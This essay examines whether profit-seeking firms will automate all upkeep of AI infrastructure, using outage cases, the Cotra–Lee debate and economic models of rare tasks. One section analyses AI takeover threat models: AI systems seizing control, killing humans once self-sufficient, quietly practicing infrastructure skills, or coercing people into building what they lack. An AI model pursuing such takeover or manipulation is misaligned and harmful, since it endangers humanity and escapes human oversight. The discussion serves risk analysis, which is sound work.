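# Will profit-driven automation remove people from the upkeep of physical infrastructure?

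## What do AI systems need people for, and what is in dispute?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on equipment that wears out. Their chips sit in data centers, which need cooling at all hours and draw electricity from power plants through a grid of lines and substations. The chips are made in factories (fabs), whose own machines need constant attention. People build this equipment and keep it working. Machines already do some of this work, and firms have good reasons to give them more of it, since automation can save on wages and technicians are hard to find. *US data center firms are struggling to fill technician vacancies* (Hale, 2026) reported that firms advertise half of their jobs for over a month.

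Firms driven only by profit might automate all of the upkeep of physical infrastructure, or they might stop where flexible human workers cost less than machines. Residual human labor is the work people still do after firms have automated everything that is profitable to automate. How much remains matters for jobs and also for safety, because an AI system that cannot run without people is in a weaker position than one that can.

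### From a failed part to its replacement

On November 2, 2023, a data center near Hillsboro, Oregon, lost power. Its operator, Flexential, rented space there to Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects internet traffic. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince (2023), described the failure in *Post mortem on the Cloudflare Control Plane and Analytics Outage*. A transformer fault cut the incoming supply, and the safety systems that responded also shut down all ten backup generators. Batteries that should have lasted ten minutes began to fail after four. Cloudflare noticed when two routers went offline. Its staff could not reach the routers remotely, so they sent a local team to the building.

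Flexential employees told Cloudflare unofficially that someone had to get to the generators and restart them by hand. The door-access system had no power either, and the night shift consisted of security staff and one technician a week into the job. Once the generators were running, staff found that the circuit breakers feeding Cloudflare's servers were faulty and that there were not enough spares on site to replace them. Flexential had to find more, and it finished the job about eleven hours after the power failed. The repair therefore also depended on people elsewhere who had made, stored and delivered the extra breakers.

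People notice this sort of repair, but they pay less attention to inspection (checking equipment for signs of trouble) and maintenance (servicing it before it fails) until these lapse. Both lapsed before a fire at the North Hyde substation in west London in March 2025. The *North Hyde Review Final Report* (2025), by NESO, the body that runs Great Britain's electricity system, traced the fire to a bushing, the insulated fitting through which high-voltage current enters a transformer. An oil sample from July 2018 had shown moisture at a level that indicated imminent failure under the owner's own guidance, but nobody acted on it. The owner then scheduled basic maintenance for 2021, 2022 and 2024 and put it off each time, first for more urgent work and later because of faults in neighboring equipment.

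When the bushing failed, automatic protection isolated the transformer in about 110 milliseconds and a standby unit took over the load without interruption. Twenty-eight minutes later a second transformer tripped, and the site lost all supply. A standby engineer had arrived by 23:50. Engineers then worked until 05:36, switching circuits and attaching portable earth connections by hand, before firefighters could safely enter. According to NESO's summary, three data centers lost grid power and kept running on backup generators.

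Machines at North Hyde carried out the responses their designers had planned, far faster than any person could. People dealt with the site in the condition the fire had left it. But people had also failed to act on a written warning for more than six years, and software is good at following up overdue items. The case is much stronger evidence that the grid needs people for physical work than that it needs them for management.

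Some data centers already use software to diagnose faults and people to make the repairs. *HardwareDx* (2026) describes a repair system for servers with more than 100 replaceable parts each, any one of which can stop the whole machine. Monitoring software takes a faulty server offline, tests gather data, and a model identifies the likely cause and prescribes a repair, which a technician carries out. If repeated attempts fail, expert technicians take over the diagnosis as well.

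Some faults don't show up in the data. 腾讯科技's *年薪6.6万美元起，我在数据中心当“AI保姆”*, a Chinese report on working as an "AI nanny", followed James Waddy, chief engineer of a data center in Ashburn, Virginia. Waddy walks some 30,000 steps a day, sniffing for burning, feeling pipes and checking whether birds have damaged the rooftop condensers. Up to 120 people may be on site, about 50 of them staff. The operator wants to raise uptime from 99.999% to 99.9999%, which would cut the yearly outage from several minutes to about 30 seconds. Meeting that standard would require people who can deal with even very rare faults.

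### Self-sufficient AI and its thresholds

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) describes AI systems that could do without Waddy and the breaker factory. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, published the essay in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She defines self-sufficient AI as a population of AI systems, along with the chips, power supply, factories and robots behind them, that could go on making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Such a population would have to maintain its existing equipment. It would also have to grow, which with today's technology means mining quartz, turning it into silicon wafers, etching chips and building power stations to run them.

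The test depends on what firms have installed as well as on what AI could do in principle. If robots could maintain power plants but people still did the work, the AI population might not survive the disappearance of people. Cotra accepts this feature of her definition because she expects a short gap between ability and use. She thinks AI companies, fabs and their suppliers would race to automate, and that regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks would delay them by no more than a couple of years. She adds that strong disagreement with this forecast would be a real disagreement about the future of AI. In economic terms, that disagreement is about how much labor people will still do.

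In a later essay in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra described three thresholds on the way to full automation, which apply to any sector of the economy. Y is what the sector produces with people and machines together, M is what the machines could produce alone, and P is what the people could produce alone.

- *Adequacy*: M rises above zero. The machines can produce something, however little, without people.
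- *Parity*: M exceeds P. Losing the machines would now hurt more than losing the people.
- *Supremacy*: M exceeds Y. Removing the people would raise output.

Farming has not reached even the first of these. If nobody could work the land, tractors and combine harvesters would stand idle and output would fall by 100%. If farmers instead lost their machines and had to work like medieval peasants, Cotra thinks yields would fall by well over 90%. The two losses add up to more than 190% because farmers and machines depend on each other. Chess is at the opposite extreme. A computer playing alone beats a team of computer and human, and the human can at best avoid doing damage by accepting every move the computer proposes.

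These thresholds measure the loss from removing people, which can differ greatly from the share of the work that machines do. Suppose machines put in 99 of every 100 hours at a mine, and people spend the remaining hour freeing a jammed conveyor that no machine can free. The mine is 99% automated but has not reached adequacy. Now suppose people put in half the hours, but only because they are cheaper than the robots that could keep the mine going without them. That mine is past adequacy. The number of remaining jobs is therefore not enough to determine whether AI systems depend on people.

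Cotra thinks AI research is already close to adequacy and will probably pass all three thresholds within several years. AI production, by which she means the whole chain of chips, fabs, fab equipment and power plants, would follow. She writes that the remaining work would then mainly be putting AI in enough places and building enough robots and other machinery for it to operate, but sceptics think the difficulty begins with that work.

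### The two arguments

Economists call two inputs substitutes if more of one, or a lower price for it, lets a firm use less of the other. They call them complements if more of one makes the other more valuable. A tractor is a substitute for the laborers who once dug the field and a complement to its driver, who can now turn over far more ground in an hour. A repair robot could be a substitute for repair workers or a complement to them. Much depends on whether the job includes something the robot cannot do cheaply or at all.

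Cotra took up the question in 2026 with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI and has long covered self-driving cars and delivery robots. Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, agree that machines will do more and more of the work. They part over the remainder. Lee's side of the exchange supplies most of the material for an argument that markets stop at cheap human labor:

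1. A firm automates a task only if a machine does it more profitably than a person.
2. The upkeep of AI infrastructure includes tasks so rare, varied or awkward that machines for them will go on costing more than people.
3. So firms will leave those tasks to people.
4. The infrastructure fails if nobody does those tasks, and no machines stand ready to take them over.
5. So AI systems will go on depending on people.

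To support the second premise, Lee points to how factories buy robots now. A simple machine bolted to the floor does 90% of a task if a person sets the box of parts down beside it, and it is cheaper and easier to repair than a humanoid robot. He expects firms to raise the machine's share to 95% or 99%, hire someone for the rest, and add more machines and workers together. The remaining work is also spread across many places. If a mine in Chile needs a person for the last 1%, that person has to be in Chile. Lee is also unsure that firms would gain much by replacing everyone. A chip fab would save on salaries but might not run much faster.

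Cotra's answer can be set out in the same way, as an argument that falling robot costs remove the remainder:

1. Firms profit from replacing people wherever machines are cheaper, or wherever a shortage of workers limits how fast they can grow.
2. As AI improves, general-purpose robots, which can take on many different physical tasks without a rebuild for each, will handle rare tasks as well as common ones.
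3. Growing production will bring the cost of these robots below the cost of people for one remaining task after another.
4. Each firm will replace its own workers for its own reasons.
5. So AI systems will stop depending on people, without anyone having intended it.

Cotra draws the second premise from the history of software. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess with specialized methods, but models trained on a very broad mix of text then learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time. She expects physical work to follow. She replies to Lee that the profit is in building more chip factories, since AI companies already strain the capacity of TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes their chips. There is little evidence from robots so far. The number of humanoids is growing quickly from a tiny base, but Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* notes that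 most buyers want them for research or marketing.

Both arguments assume that firms seek profit, so evidence of that motive doesn't support one over the other. They disagree about whether machines for the last, unusual jobs will keep costing more than people. The argument for lasting dependence is also weak at its fourth premise, because the first three establish only that people are the cheapest option, not that they are irreplaceable.

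### Why dependence bears on AI takeover

Some researchers fear that AI systems with goals of their own could seize control from humanity and perhaps kill everyone. Dependence on people is an obstacle to the second. An essay from AI Impacts, a research group, argues that an AI which killed all humans today would probably doom itself too. Parts of the grid would break and nobody would make new ones. The graphics chips that AI runs on last about five to seven years, and much of the knowledge needed to replace them sits in the heads of engineers. A system with long-term goals would thus defeat those goals by destroying or disabling the people who keep it running. (A system without such goals would lack this reason for restraint, though the usual argument for expecting it to seek power would be weaker as well.)

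An AI might practice the necessary skills beforehand. AI Impacts replies that people would find it much easier to spot an AI running its own grid or making semiconductors than to spot deceptive intentions. This is a fair objection if the practice has to be secret. But if the falling-cost argument is right, firms would openly give AI this practice because doing so would be profitable.

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, writes that his team looked for ways AI could cause human extinction and found four things it would need, including the ability to carry on without human support. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that an AI which had already taken control could keep people working until it no longer needed them. Cotra likewise thinks AI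 systems could plausibly take over and hold power while people still did key physical tasks, or could manipulate and coerce some people into building what the systems lacked. AI's dependence on people therefore protects them better from being killed than from being controlled.

### How far apart the forecasts are

Cotra wrote in January 2026 that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten, by early 2036. She kept the ten-year figure in the debate. Lee put the chance at less than 10% within 20 years, by 2046. His median was 50 years, and he gave a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens. These are only two people's estimates, but both have thought about the matter in detail, and their middle estimates are about 40 years apart.

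Lee gives "never" at most 20%, so he expects AI systems' dependence on people to end eventually, but only after a long delay. His reason is that physical technologies spread slowly even after they work. Six years before the debate, he had watched sidewalk robots from the company Starship deliver lunches at a university and had written that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but the robots are still not everywhere. He suspects that repairs, human upkeep and thin margins held them back. For humanoids, he allows 10 to 20 years between a prototype with all the abilities of a human body and a cost-effective fleet of 100 million or more.

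Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their AI than by their hardware, and AI is improving fast. Her forecast also allows that highly intelligent systems could direct laboratory work that produces tiny self-replicating machines, in which case the economics of repair would not matter. The two forecasts therefore differ partly for reasons unrelated to wages or the price of robots.

Lee and Cotra come closer to agreeing on a weaker milestone, in which AI directs a society of people wearing cameras and earpieces. Lee accepts that this could in theory happen a decade or more before robots could replace those people, though he thinks it would take tens of millions of them. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems also need tens of millions of people. The two would also watch for somewhat different signs. If robotics advances quickly but factories build few humanoids, Lee will conclude that people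 are keeping an essential role alongside specialized machines. Cotra would rather map the whole chain, from power plants to chip fabs, and track how many of its tasks pass to machines of any kind.

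## When does it pay to automate a rare, messy task?

Lee expects firms to leave some jobs to people because those jobs are too rare or too awkward to be worth automating. A short calculation shows what this claim about costs depends on.

### The break-even point

Suppose a firm can automate a repair by paying *F* once, to design the machine, buy it and teach it the job. After that each repair costs *c* in electricity, wear and supervision. A person costs *h* per repair, including travel. Over *n* repairs the person costs *nh* and the machine costs *F* + *nc*, so the machine is cheaper when

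*n*(*h* − *c*) > *F*, or equivalently *n* > *F*/(*h* − *c*).

The right-hand side is the break-even point, the number of times a task must recur before automating it costs less than paying people to do it. If *F* is $200,000, *h* is $300 and *c* is $50, each automated repair saves $250, so the firm needs 800 repairs to break even. If *c* is as high as *h*, automation saves nothing per repair and the firm never recovers *F*.

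A job that comes up four times a year at one site takes 200 years to reach 800, long after the machine has worn out. If the machine lasts five years, the site needs 160 such jobs a year to break even, or about 185 if the firm could otherwise earn 5% on its money. For most odd jobs, calling someone is cheaper. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, for example, has paid gig workers to shut car doors that passengers left open.

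Rarity keeps *n* low, and messiness raises *c*. Suppose the machine fails at a fraction *p* of its jobs and the firm then has to send a person anyway. The average job costs *c* + *ph*. If the machine fails 30% of the time, the average cost is $140 and the break-even point rises to 1,250 jobs. At a 50% failure rate, it rises to 2,000. If the machine fails more than five times in six, it never pays, even if it cost nothing to build. These figures also assume that a failed attempt does no damage, which is optimistic for a robot working inside a substation.

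But a human repair costs more than wages and travel if the equipment stands idle until the technician arrives. If the wait costs another $1,000 in lost business, each automated repair saves $1,250 and the firm needs only 160 repairs to break even. For an operator trying to cut its outages to 30 seconds a year, faster repairs could easily matter more than savings on wages.

Sharing *F* changes the result far more than any of this. A thousand sites with four such jobs a year have 4,000 in total, so they pass 800 in less than eleven weeks. Each site's share of *F* is $200, less than the saving on a single repair. But sites can share only the part of *F* that they can copy. A design or a trained model costs almost nothing to duplicate, whereas every site has to buy its own robot. Suppose $150,000 of the $200,000 goes to design and training and $50,000 to the robot (an illustration, not a market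 price). However many sites join in, each still has to earn back its $50,000, which takes 200 jobs, or 50 years. Robots could travel from site to site as repair crews do, but that would raise *c*.

It is better to give the robot more kinds of work. If it can handle 50 kinds of rare repair, each needed four times a year, it does 200 jobs a year and pays for itself in one year. Each additional kind of repair then has to cover only the cost of teaching the robot to do it. If the teaching costs $20,000, recovering that takes 80 jobs, which would take 20 years at one site but about a week across a thousand sites.

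These rare repairs are part of the long tail of tasks, the many kinds of job that each occur rarely but together make up a large share of the work. Automating them cheaply requires a robot that can do many kinds of job, so that its cost is spread across them and it isn't idle for most of the year. It also requires skills that carry over from one site to the next, because retraining the robot at every site would be expensive.

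### Evidence from computer vision

Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, used the same reasoning to ask which tasks firms would hand over to computer vision, software that interprets images. In their example, a bakery employs five bakers at $48,000 a year each. Checking that ingredients have not spoiled makes up about 6% of a baker's duties, so a camera system that did all the checking would save about $14,000 a year. The system would cost far more than that to develop and maintain. They estimated that in the US economy outside farming, only 23% of the pay for tasks that computer vision could take over went to tasks worth automating at the costs of the time.

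*The last mile problem in AI*, a Brookings paper by members of the same team, reports that even a firm with more than a million workers would be too small to automate the last 15% of its vision work. Some tasks would not be worth automating even if a system cost $1,000, because too few people do them for too little of the day. Each equal increase in the share of work worth automating requires costs to fall by the same large proportion.

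Those estimates treated automation as a yes-or-no choice. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, let the firm decide how accurate a system to build. That allows for partial automation, in which a machine does part of a task and a person does the rest. If *W* is what the firm now pays people for the task, its cost with AI is

[*δ*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *δ*)]*W* + *κ*.

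Here *δ* is the part of the task that depends on seeing, *r* is the fraction of that visual work the system saves, and *κ* is the cost of building and running the system. Greater accuracy raises both *r* and *κ*. The firm should keep improving the system until another dollar spent on accuracy saves less than a dollar of pay.

Li and colleagues measure *r* as the uncertainty a system removes, divided by the uncertainty a competent worker would have removed alone. For example, many diagnoses are possible before anyone looks at an X-ray, and a system might cut the list to three and leave a radiologist to choose among them. Li and colleagues assume that the human's working time falls by the same fraction, and cite experiments in which people take longer to respond when there is more uncertainty to resolve.

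To find out how fast *κ* rises, they trained an image-recognition model in 80 set-ups, varying its size, the amount of data, the length of training and the number of categories it had to tell apart, and fitted a curve to the results. With two categories, a small system could replace 80% of the human's visual work. A larger one, with four times the data and a hundred times the training computation, could replace 91%. With 500 categories, the same increase raised the figure from 35% to 75%. Savings on wages grow roughly in line with the uncertainty removed, but each further gain costs more than the one before, so the cheapest choice is often to automate only part of the work and keep a person for the rest.

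Li and colleagues applied this to 420 visual tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what workers do. In 2023 they surveyed 3,778 people, each familiar with one of 263 occupations, and asked how often workers get a task wrong and how often someone guessing blind would. GPT-4o, a language model, estimated how many separate judgments each task involves and how many categories each judgment has, and five researchers checked its answers. Wages and firm sizes came from official statistics. Engineering and maintenance cost about $3.5 million per system over five years, excluding data and computing. A bakery would need roughly 240 bakers to cover that cost alone. The $3.5 million estimate is less reliable than the other inputs because it comes from a single IBM project, which involved forecasting rather than vision.

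If every firm built its own systems, firms would automate work worth 10.8% of the pay for visual tasks, with 8.4 points from partial automation and 2.4 from full automation. More than 99.99% of firms would automate nothing, because most firms are small. If the firms in each industry group shared one system per task, the automated share would rise to 96.7%. If the whole economy shared one system per task, it would reach 99.6%, with 95.8 points from full automation.

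These results fit poorly with Li and colleagues' conclusion that partial automation is often the long-run outcome, not just a stage on the way to full automation. In *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow's Workforce?*, Krass quotes Martin Fleming, one of Li's coauthors, as saying that full automation is limited to relatively few tasks. In their model, that is true when each firm builds its own system, but when firms share systems, full automation is the better choice in almost every case. Even the partial systems that industry groups would choose do 93% of the visual work on average.

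Complicated tasks are the main exception. Airport security screeners mostly sort images into fewer than ten categories, and an industry-wide system would take over nearly all of that work. Zoologists may have to tell some 250 species apart, and the best system for them is a partial one that saves less than half of the visual work.

Stackpole's *Automation may be possible — but when will businesses want to do it?* points out that sharing would require firms to pool their data and hand parts of their work to an outside supplier. Data center operators may not want their rivals to see their breakdowns. Equipment makers are in a better position because they sell to all of the operators.

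Li and colleagues assume that accuracy, not physical ability, limits the machine, so the 11% is not a forecast for repair work. When a truck driver inspects a vehicle, their model covers looking at the oil level but not listening for engine trouble or feeling the tires. Much of what James Waddy does on his rounds in Ashburn also depends on hearing and touch. Even if the whole economy shared vision systems, they would replace work worth less than 4% of all US pay.

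The jump from 11% to nearly 100% is probably too optimistic for physical work, because it relies on firms copying software, whereas every site would need its own robot. Other assumptions are too pessimistic. Li and colleagues assume that engineers train a separate system for each kind of visual judgment, but a general model may learn a new one with little extra training. They count savings on wages but not savings from shorter outages. And much of the fixed cost is engineers' pay, though AI can increasingly do engineers' work. I still expect the last few percent to be expensive for robots, since Lee describes the same pattern in factories.

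### Factories that went back to people

Some firms have automated physical work and then changed their minds, and their reasons show more directly what goes wrong.

In 2018 Tesla could not build its Model 3 fast enough. It had filled the production line with robots, including one that used a vision system to lay fiberglass mats on battery packs. Elon Musk, its chief executive, told investors that May that the robot kept failing to pick up the mats or putting them in the wrong place, and that people were far better at the job. He had already written on Twitter that excessive automation was his mistake and that "humans are underrated". Tesla returned some of the work on the line to people. The problem with the mats was capability, since the robot failed so often that a cheaper one would have been no better. Tesla later tested a car without the mats, found it no noisier, and stopped using them.

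Markus Schäfer, head of production at Mercedes-Benz, told Bloomberg in 2016 that robots could not cope with the number of variants of the S-Class sedan that customers ordered, and that the company was saving money by employing more people. Workers could switch the line to a new pattern in a weekend, while reprogramming the robots took weeks. The robots could do the work once programmed, but each change meant paying part of *F* again, and each variant had fewer cars to spread that cost over. Of the three cases, this is the closest to repair, where the next job may look little like the last. Mercedes still used machines, giving its workers smaller robots to work with.

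Adidas built two highly automated shoe factories, called Speedfactories, in Germany and near Atlanta. In November 2019 it announced that it would close both and use some of the technology at suppliers in Asia, where people already made most of its shoes. It said this would be more economical and flexible. The two plants were meant to make about a million pairs a year, while Adidas sold more than 400 million. The machines did make shoes, though only certain models, so the plants seem to have failed mainly because of cost and scale.

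All three cases come from factories that repeat their work thousands of times, which should favor machines. A rare repair is harder to automate. But the cases date from before robots could draw on large general models, so Tesla's trouble with soft materials may be weak evidence about robots now. The trouble at Mercedes will last as long as teaching a robot something new is expensive.

### Does the long tail ever end?

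If teaching machines cost less, more of the tasks on the list would be worth automating, but some might never be. Two groups of economists have modeled what happens as machines gradually take over all the tasks.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) ranks human tasks by complexity, and suggests measuring complexity by the computation a machine needs to do the task. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do everything people can.) In the paper's model, machines can at any moment do every task below some level of complexity and none above it, and that level rises exponentially. The effect on wages depends on how many tasks are above the level and how far above it they are.

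If there is a most complex task, machines can do it within a finite time. People then have no task to themselves, and their wage falls to the return on a machine doing the same work. Korinek and Suh motivate this case by the finite computing power of the human brain. If task complexity has no limit, some tasks always remain for people, but that does not guarantee good wages. Workers who lose their tasks crowd into the remaining ones, which pushes pay down. The remaining tasks also become more valuable, which pushes pay up, if firms build machines fast enough to make everything else plentiful.

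Which effect is stronger depends on how thick the tail is. Let *x* be the percentage by which the share of tasks that machines can't do shrinks each year. A thick tail means a low *x*. With the values Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, long-run wage growth is twice *x* when *x* is at most 9%. Between 9% and 18%, investment can no longer keep up and wage growth declines. Above 18%, wages collapse. In their business-as-usual case, *x* is 1% and wages grow about 2% a year. Nobody has measured the tail, so these thresholds illustrate the mechanism but aren't forecasts.

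Even a thick tail of complex tasks may not be enough to keep wages rising. Korinek and Suh add to their model something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, with a 10% share of output. In the business-as-usual case, wages then peak after about ten years, and after 25 a worker's wage is no higher than the return on the machine that could replace him. If machines also do research in the model, faster technical progress raises wages again.

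Their model is about pay, and people can still have work when pay is low. After wages collapse in the model, people do some of the same tasks as machines because they cost the same at that wage. A task can also be rare without being complex. Freeing a corroded bolt on a forty-year-old valve may be simple for any technician but come up only once a decade. If human abilities are finite, machines should eventually be able to do it, but sending a person could still be cheaper.

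*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) centers its model on that question of cost. In the model, machines improve at a task as data about it accumulate, and every job adds data, whether a person or a machine does it. A machine's productivity at a task is proportional to *D*^*η*, where *D* is the amount of data and *η* lies between 0 and 1, so each addition helps less than the last. Firms automate a task once using machines is cheaper than paying people.

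Whether machines eventually take over every task depends first on *σ*, a measure of how easily the output of one task can replace that of another. Farboodi and colleagues prove that full automation follows in the long run if *σ* is at most 1/*η*. With an *η* of 0.2, the limit is 5. When tasks are poor substitutes, the economy still needs all of them, so even neglected tasks keep producing data until machines can do them more cheaply. When tasks are very good substitutes, and differ enough in how much machines gain from data, investment flows to the tasks that machines already do well and automation stalls. But if data from every task help with every other, directly or through a chain of tasks in between, full automation follows whatever the value of *σ*.

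Lee is right that the infrastructure fails if nobody does the odd jobs, but in this model that is why machines eventually take them over. People have to keep doing the jobs, and their work produces the data used to train the machines that replace them.

Full automation could take a long time. With a fixed stock of machines and no spillovers, the share of tasks left to people eventually shrinks in proportion to *t*^(−*η*/(1−*η*)), where *t* is time. If *η* is 0.2, the exponent is −1/4, and the time elapsed has to grow sixteenfold for the human share to halve. People keep these last tasks because they cost less than the machines that could do them. Their role may also end sooner than the formula suggests. When Farboodi and colleagues let the stock of machines grow, in a simpler version of the model where all tasks are alike, full automation arrives in a finite time.

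Several assumptions in Farboodi and colleagues' model fit repair work badly. They assume that data never go out of date, but lessons from one generation of servers may be of little use for the next. The model's list of tasks is fixed, while new equipment brings new faults. They accept that people could keep a temporary advantage if new tasks appeared fast enough. Machines in the model can also keep improving without limit. Finally, they assume that work leaves usable data behind, but a technician who frees a jammed breaker with no camera running leaves none.

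Rare repairs produce little data even when someone records them all, so it matters most for these repairs whether a robot can apply skills it learned on common ones. Farboodi and colleagues note that computer scientists still dispute how far AI skills transfer. In her forecast for general-purpose robots, Cotra assumes that they transfer well. If she is right, teaching a robot one more job will cost very little, and a job's rarity will no longer be a reason to leave it to a person.

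## What happens to the last tasks that only people can do?

If robots learn less generally than Cotra expects, firms will automate most of the upkeep of a site and leave people a few tasks that no machine does well. Those tasks may take little time, but the machines' work is worth little unless somebody does them properly. This gives the remaining workers a strong bargaining position, though it can also give firms a strong reason to replace them.

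### One bad seal

The space shuttle Challenger had thousands of components. It exploded in 1986 because cold weather on launch day stopped its O-rings, the seals in a booster rocket, from working. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, built a theory of production around failures of this kind. A product takes *n* tasks, and the quality *q* of a task is the share of the product's full value that survives it, on average. A *q* of 0.95 can mean a 95% chance of perfect work and a 5% chance of ruining the product, or work that always costs the product a twentieth of its value. Leaving out machinery, expected output is

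*Y* = *nB* × *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ,

where *B* is output per worker when every task goes perfectly. Economists call this O-ring production: the qualities of all tasks multiply, so one badly done task spoils the whole.

If nine of ten tasks have a quality of 0.99 and the tenth has a quality of 0.5, the nine good tasks multiply to about 0.91 and the bad one cuts the product to 0.46. Making one of the good tasks perfect adds less than half a percentage point, while raising the bad one to 0.9 brings the product to 0.82.

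The gain from fixing the bad task also depends on the other nine. If their quality were 0.9 rather than 0.99, the same improvement would add only 0.15 instead of 0.37. Kremer concludes that firms with excellent workers in nine jobs will bid the most for an excellent tenth. A firm with nine excellent machines has the same reason to pay for a reliable technician.

Kremer assumes that a firm cannot substitute quantity for quality, since two mediocre chefs cannot replace a good one. In infrastructure, engineers often can, by installing spares. If two backup generators each start 90% of the time and fail independently, there is a 99% chance that at least one will start. At Hillsboro the failures were not independent, and all ten generators shut down together. Spares protect a site well against the failure of a single part, but much less against a fault that also disables the spares.

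When tasks are done in sequence, the best workers should do the last ones, because a mistake there ruins the most earlier work. Kremer's example is Rembrandt, whose assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure before he added the face and hands. By the same reasoning, a utility might still have a person restore power to a repaired substation long after machines have taken over the digging and lifting.

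### Doing fewer tasks better

Kremer gives each task its own worker. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, consider one worker who does several tasks, some of which the firm could hand to machines. An essay by two economists, *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, goes through the model. The worker has *h* hours and *n* tasks, and the quality of a task is *a* times the hours spent on it, where *a* is the worker's productivity. (Quality is no longer a probability here, so it can exceed 1.) Dividing the time equally gives each task *h*/*n* hours, and output is

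(*ah*/*n*)^*n*.

A machine does a task at a fixed quality *θ* for a rent *r*. If machines take over *k* tasks, the worker divides the same hours among the *n* − *k* that remain, and output becomes

*θ*^*k* × [*ah*/(*n* − *k*)]^(*n* − *k*).

Output therefore rises if

*θ* > (*ah*/*n*) × [(*n* − *k*)/*n*]^((*n* − *k*)/*k*).

As long as the worker keeps at least one task, a machine can be worse than the worker was and still raise output, because the worker has more time for the remaining tasks. If a machine takes over one of ten tasks, the other nine each get 11% more time and improve by 11%. Together, these improvements multiply output by about 2.6, so output rises as long as the machine's quality is above about 39% of the worker's. Gans and Goldfarb call this gain the focus mechanism.

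Focus also makes the last task harder to automate. A worker who started with ten tasks and has one left spends the whole day on it and does it ten times as well as before. A machine that only matched the worker's original quality would more than double output if it took over the first task, but would cut output by 90% if it took over the last.

These figures are too optimistic for much repair work, because they are based on the assumption that quality rises in proportion to time. A technician with more hours for inspection may well find more faults, but extra time does little to improve a task like resetting a circuit breaker.

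Firms can also automate several tasks at once. Suppose a worker divides the day equally among three tasks, does each at quality 1, and so produces one unit. A machine does one task at quality 2 and rents for the value of five units. With one machine, the worker has 1.5 times as long for each remaining task, so output is 2 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 4.5, and the gain of 3.5 doesn't cover the rent. With two machines, the worker spends the whole day on the last task, so output is 2 × 2 × 3 = 12, a gain of 11 for a rent of 10. The firm therefore rents two machines or none. If machine quality improves gradually, the firm automates nothing until quality reaches about 1.9, then automates two tasks together. A study that looked at one task at a time would miss this.

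Repair work has a simpler reason for bundling. If a machine takes over four of a technician's five tasks, the site still needs the technician within reach, so most of the saving comes when the machine takes over the fifth.

### Who gets the gain?

Gans and Goldfarb show that labor income can rise under partial automation, because good machines increase the value of the tasks they leave to people. The economist David Autor made the same point in 2015, writing that when some steps become cheaper or more reliable, the steps people still do become more valuable (quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work*, 2022). *O-Ring Automation*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, cites Gans and Goldfarb's paper as further evidence that labor's share of income is unlikely to collapse. The paper supports that conclusion only while automation stays partial, and it does not show that automation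 will stay partial.

Even under partial automation, higher output need not mean higher pay. If many people can do the remaining task, the firm can pay the going rate and keep the gain. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans reports work by Autor and Neil Thompson on how wages depend on which tasks are automated. When software takes over an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the harder problems remain, so fewer people qualify for the job and wages can rise. If it takes over the expert work instead, more people qualify, and wages can fall while employment rises. For ordinary technicians, the HardwareDx system looks more like the second case, since a model makes the diagnosis and they act on it.

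The number of jobs also depends on demand. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives the example of ten workers who each make one calculator a day and then learn to make ten. Nine of them lose their jobs if customers still want only ten calculators a day, but the firm hires more workers if lower prices bring in enough new customers. Cheaper maintenance won't cause many more breakdowns, but it could make more data centers worth building, and each new one needs upkeep.

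### The reward for replacing the last worker

The same model shows how much a firm would pay to keep its last worker. Let *V* be the yearly value of output when every task has a quality of 1, and *q* the worker's quality at the one remaining task. Machines do the rest at quality *θ*. If a machine takes the last task too, the firm loses *Vθ*^(*n*−1) × (*q* − *θ*) in output, saves the wage and pays one more rent. The most it would pay the worker is therefore

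*r* + *Vθ*^(*n*−1) × (*q* − *θ*).

Suppose there are ten tasks, *V* is $2 million and *q* is 1. When machines reach a quality of 0.8, the worker is worth up to $54,000 a year more than the rent of another machine. This maximum rises to $77,000 at 0.9, then falls to $63,000 at 0.95, $18,000 at 0.99 and nothing at 1. Better machines therefore raise the worker's extra value until they are 90% as good at the job, and lower it after that.

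This decline happens because the machines improve at all ten tasks together. If they reach 0.99 at nine tasks but stay at 0.5 at the tenth, as in the O-ring example, the worker is worth up to $913,000 more than a machine. So a bottleneck task protects a worker as long as machines remain clearly worse at it, however good they become at the others.

A robot maker's incentive to replace this worker depends on who receives this high value. The incentive is strong if the technician earns close to $913,000. But if plenty of technicians will do the job for $70,000, a robot that does it equally well saves the firm only $70,000, so the worker may not be worth replacing even though the plant would fail with nobody in the job. This supports Lee's argument better than the usual claim that bottlenecks are valuable, since the workers who remain in his account are there because they are cheap. Cotra has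 to reply that there will be too few of these workers or that people slow the plant down, since in either case a robot would save the firm more than a wage.

High pay attracts automation in practice too. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2024) argue in *Automation and Rent Dissipation* that firms target jobs that pay more than the workers could earn elsewhere, and that automation removes the extra pay. In the model of *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations*, the threat of automation alone weakens workers in wage negotiations. Gans accepts that the effect on wages is harder to predict once full automation becomes credible, because the worker may contribute more while the firm has a better alternative.

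The number of human tasks left on a site also matters. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* compares two firms that could each automate a task for $10 million. At one firm, the worker has 19 other tasks and stays. At the other, it is the worker's last task, so the firm also saves the whole wage. A commenter on the essay inferred that such jobs would vanish abruptly, after a period in which the workers had become more and more valuable.

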